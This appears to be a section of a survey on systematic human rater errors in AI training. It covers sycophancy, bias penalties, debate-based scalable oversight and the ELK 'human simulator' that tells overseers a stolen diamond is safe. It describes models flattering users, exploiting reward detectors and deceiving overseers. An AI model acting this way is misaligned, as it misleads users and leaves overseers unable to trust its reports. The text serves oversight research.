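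Comparisons alone can't show whether a researcher is looking at a slip, a consistent error or a disagreement. Asking the same rater again helps detect slips, and showing the rater a reliable source helps separate errors from disagreements. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) finds that sycophancy research doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers it calls sycophantic, and that these answers are hard to distinguish from related behaviour. Agreeing with a user about a fact is easier to classify as an error than being supportive about a poem.

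### Diverse raters and expert audits

Recruiting different kinds of raters reduces a bias if the groups err in opposite directions. If half the raters overvalue agreement by 0.3 and the other half undervalue it by 0.1, the average bias is 0.1 instead of 0.3. But recruiting a more varied panel doesn't remove a false belief that is common in every group.

Shapira and colleagues suggest having different people write the questions and judge the answers. A rater who wrote the question may reward an answer for repeating their own mistake, while an independent rater is less likely to share it. They present this as a conjecture. The crowd-workers who judged the misconceptions had not written the questions, and they still sometimes chose the false answer, so the change would probably reduce the bias but not remove it.

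Expert audits can measure the bias, but as with the Sphynx photographs, only in categories that somebody thought to check. An auditor might take questions in which the user states something false and have specialists with access to sources compare the answers. If ordinary raters favour agreeing with the user by log odds of 0.3 and the specialists oppose it by 1, the estimated bias is 1.3.

Expert judgment is also an imperfect standard. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys evaluate legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. When attorneys compared two documents, they chose the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents against detailed criteria, their scores matched the intended order of a pair only 54.2% of the time, and the work took more than twice as long. An audit's result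 can therefore depend heavily on how it collects expert judgments. The intended order was only a proxy for quality, since it came from the instructions given to the model.

Yang and colleagues also warn that high agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that they are judging quality. They may all be responding to the same superficial cues.

### Modelling the bias

Researchers can try to subtract a known bias from the reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, without assuming the relation is linear, and reports improvements on several benchmarks. The curve doesn't separate a preference for extra words from a preference for extra information, so subtracting it may also remove some legitimate preference.

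For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of each agreeing answer, with

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac1\beta\log\frac{E[e^{\beta R}\mid\text{agrees}]}{E[e^{\beta R}\mid\text{corrects}]}\right\}.$$

When training is gentle, this is close to the difference between the average scores of the two kinds of answer. The penalty requires a detector that recognises even implied agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also applies only where the user's belief is false, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. This may be hardest to find out on the questions where raters are most likely to be fooled.

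Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler approach, adding a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. With the request, the reward model selected truthful answers somewhat more often than without it, but much less often than an ideal judge would have. On the hardest misconceptions, when choosing among 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, the reward model without the request still picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge.

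Subtracting one bias can strengthen another. Suppose the reward is $r+b_1+b_2$, where $b_1$ is a taste for length and $b_2$ a taste for agreement. The first small step of training changes the average of $b_2$ in proportion to

$$\mathrm{Var}(b_2)+\mathrm{Cov}(r,b_2)+\mathrm{Cov}(b_1,b_2).$$

Removing $b_1$ from the reward removes the last term. If agreeing answers tend to be shorter, that term is negative, so the length bias had been slowing the rise in agreement. With values of 0.10, 0 and −0.08 for the three terms, agreement rises five times as fast once the length bias is removed.

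Lamparth and colleagues found that this covariance can be negative. They examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for differences between models and questions.

In their training experiment, however, penalizing length shifted the optimization pressure to other behavior. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters, with a length penalty subtracted from its reward. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens without a significant change in sycophancy, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Reinforcement learning without the penalty had left both confidence and accuracy unchanged. Accuracy on multiple-choice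 questions didn't change, so a multiple-choice test would not have shown the decline.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a bias has disappeared or moved, even if the true quality of every answer is known, because the outcome depends on which answers the policy learns to write. They therefore recommend measuring quality and several possible biases on the trained policy's own answers. None of the 30 papers on bias correction that they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared, though some of the corrections may have worked.

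### Debates that allow for wrong judgements

Other proposals try to make the conclusions depend less on any one human judgement. In *debate*, a form of *scalable oversight*, two AI systems argue about a claim too complicated for a person to check directly, and a person judges only small parts of the argument. Scalable oversight still depends on human judges, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors.

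Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes what a debate would need to withstand such errors. Systematic errors require asking the judge different questions, rather than asking more times as with random errors. For example, a judge who always mistakes a Sphynx cat for a dog in photographs might still correctly answer questions about its teeth or its parents.

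The proposal assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument survives every such set of errors. A single decisive photograph wouldn't be enough, because Bob could reverse the judge's answer about it.

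The guarantee depends on which questions are used to measure the judge's error rate. If a judge is wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally face, but the debaters learn to draw half of their questions from that 1%, the judge will be wrong half the time in actual debates. An average noise rate can differ from the rate within a group in the same way, except that here the debaters help to choose the group. Irving notes that researchers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but the error rate on those questions remains an assumption.

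The protocol can also be too strict. A commenter on the post points out that all the questions relevant to one claim may amount to less than $\varepsilon$ of the total, so Bob could rewrite every answer Alice needs and she would lose even when she is right. It is unclear how to choose $\varepsilon$ when nobody knows the correct answers. Suggestions in the discussion include giving a sample of questions to larger, more expert teams, or raising $\varepsilon$ until useful work becomes impossible and then lowering it a little. The second method bases $\varepsilon$ on what is practical rather than on how often judges are wrong.

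Irving presents this as theory and leaves open how well it works for debaters with limited computing power. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues), a later paper that Irving co-wrote, argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce systematic errors that nobody detects, because people's judgement of such work is flawed. According to a post presenting the paper, debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, if the judge is wrong about the Sphynx's teeth for the same reason as about its photograph, a second line of argument adds little.

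### Learning to predict the rater

All these responses try to improve the judgements that a model learns from. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worry about what the model learns even when most of those judgements are correct. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what the vault's camera will show. People train an added component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

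The reporter could learn two strategies. A *direct translator* answers from what the system has inferred about the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the camera footage. Their answers agree whenever people can see what happened. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator says the diamond is safe.

Systematic errors in the training labels favour the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 100 wrong, all because the same camera trick fooled them. The translator disagrees with those 100 labels, but the simulator reproduces them and gets a perfect score. If the 100 errors were random, the simulator would have no such advantage, because it could not predict them. Similarly, a reward model that learns $r+b$ fits the comparisons best because it predicts the raters' bias as well as their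 judgement of quality.

Removing all the errors wouldn't settle which strategy training produces. Christiano and colleagues consider training only on videos that people can label with confidence. Both the translator and the simulator then fit every label, and it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. The translator might be simpler because the system already represents what happened in the vault, but the simulator might be simpler if those representations are hard to translate into human terms. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider a worst case, so their argument shows that ordinary training could fail in this way, but not how often it would.

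One could add a training incentive that favours the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A translator's answers would vary more because, unlike a simulator, it distinguishes a real diamond from a fake that looks the same on camera. But a simulator could earn this reward by choosing at random among explanations a person would find plausible.

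In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues propose looking for knowledge directly in a model's internal activations, without using human labels. This removes the incentive to copy raters' mistakes, but a pattern found this way may still represent what people believe rather than what is true, because the model was trained on human writing.
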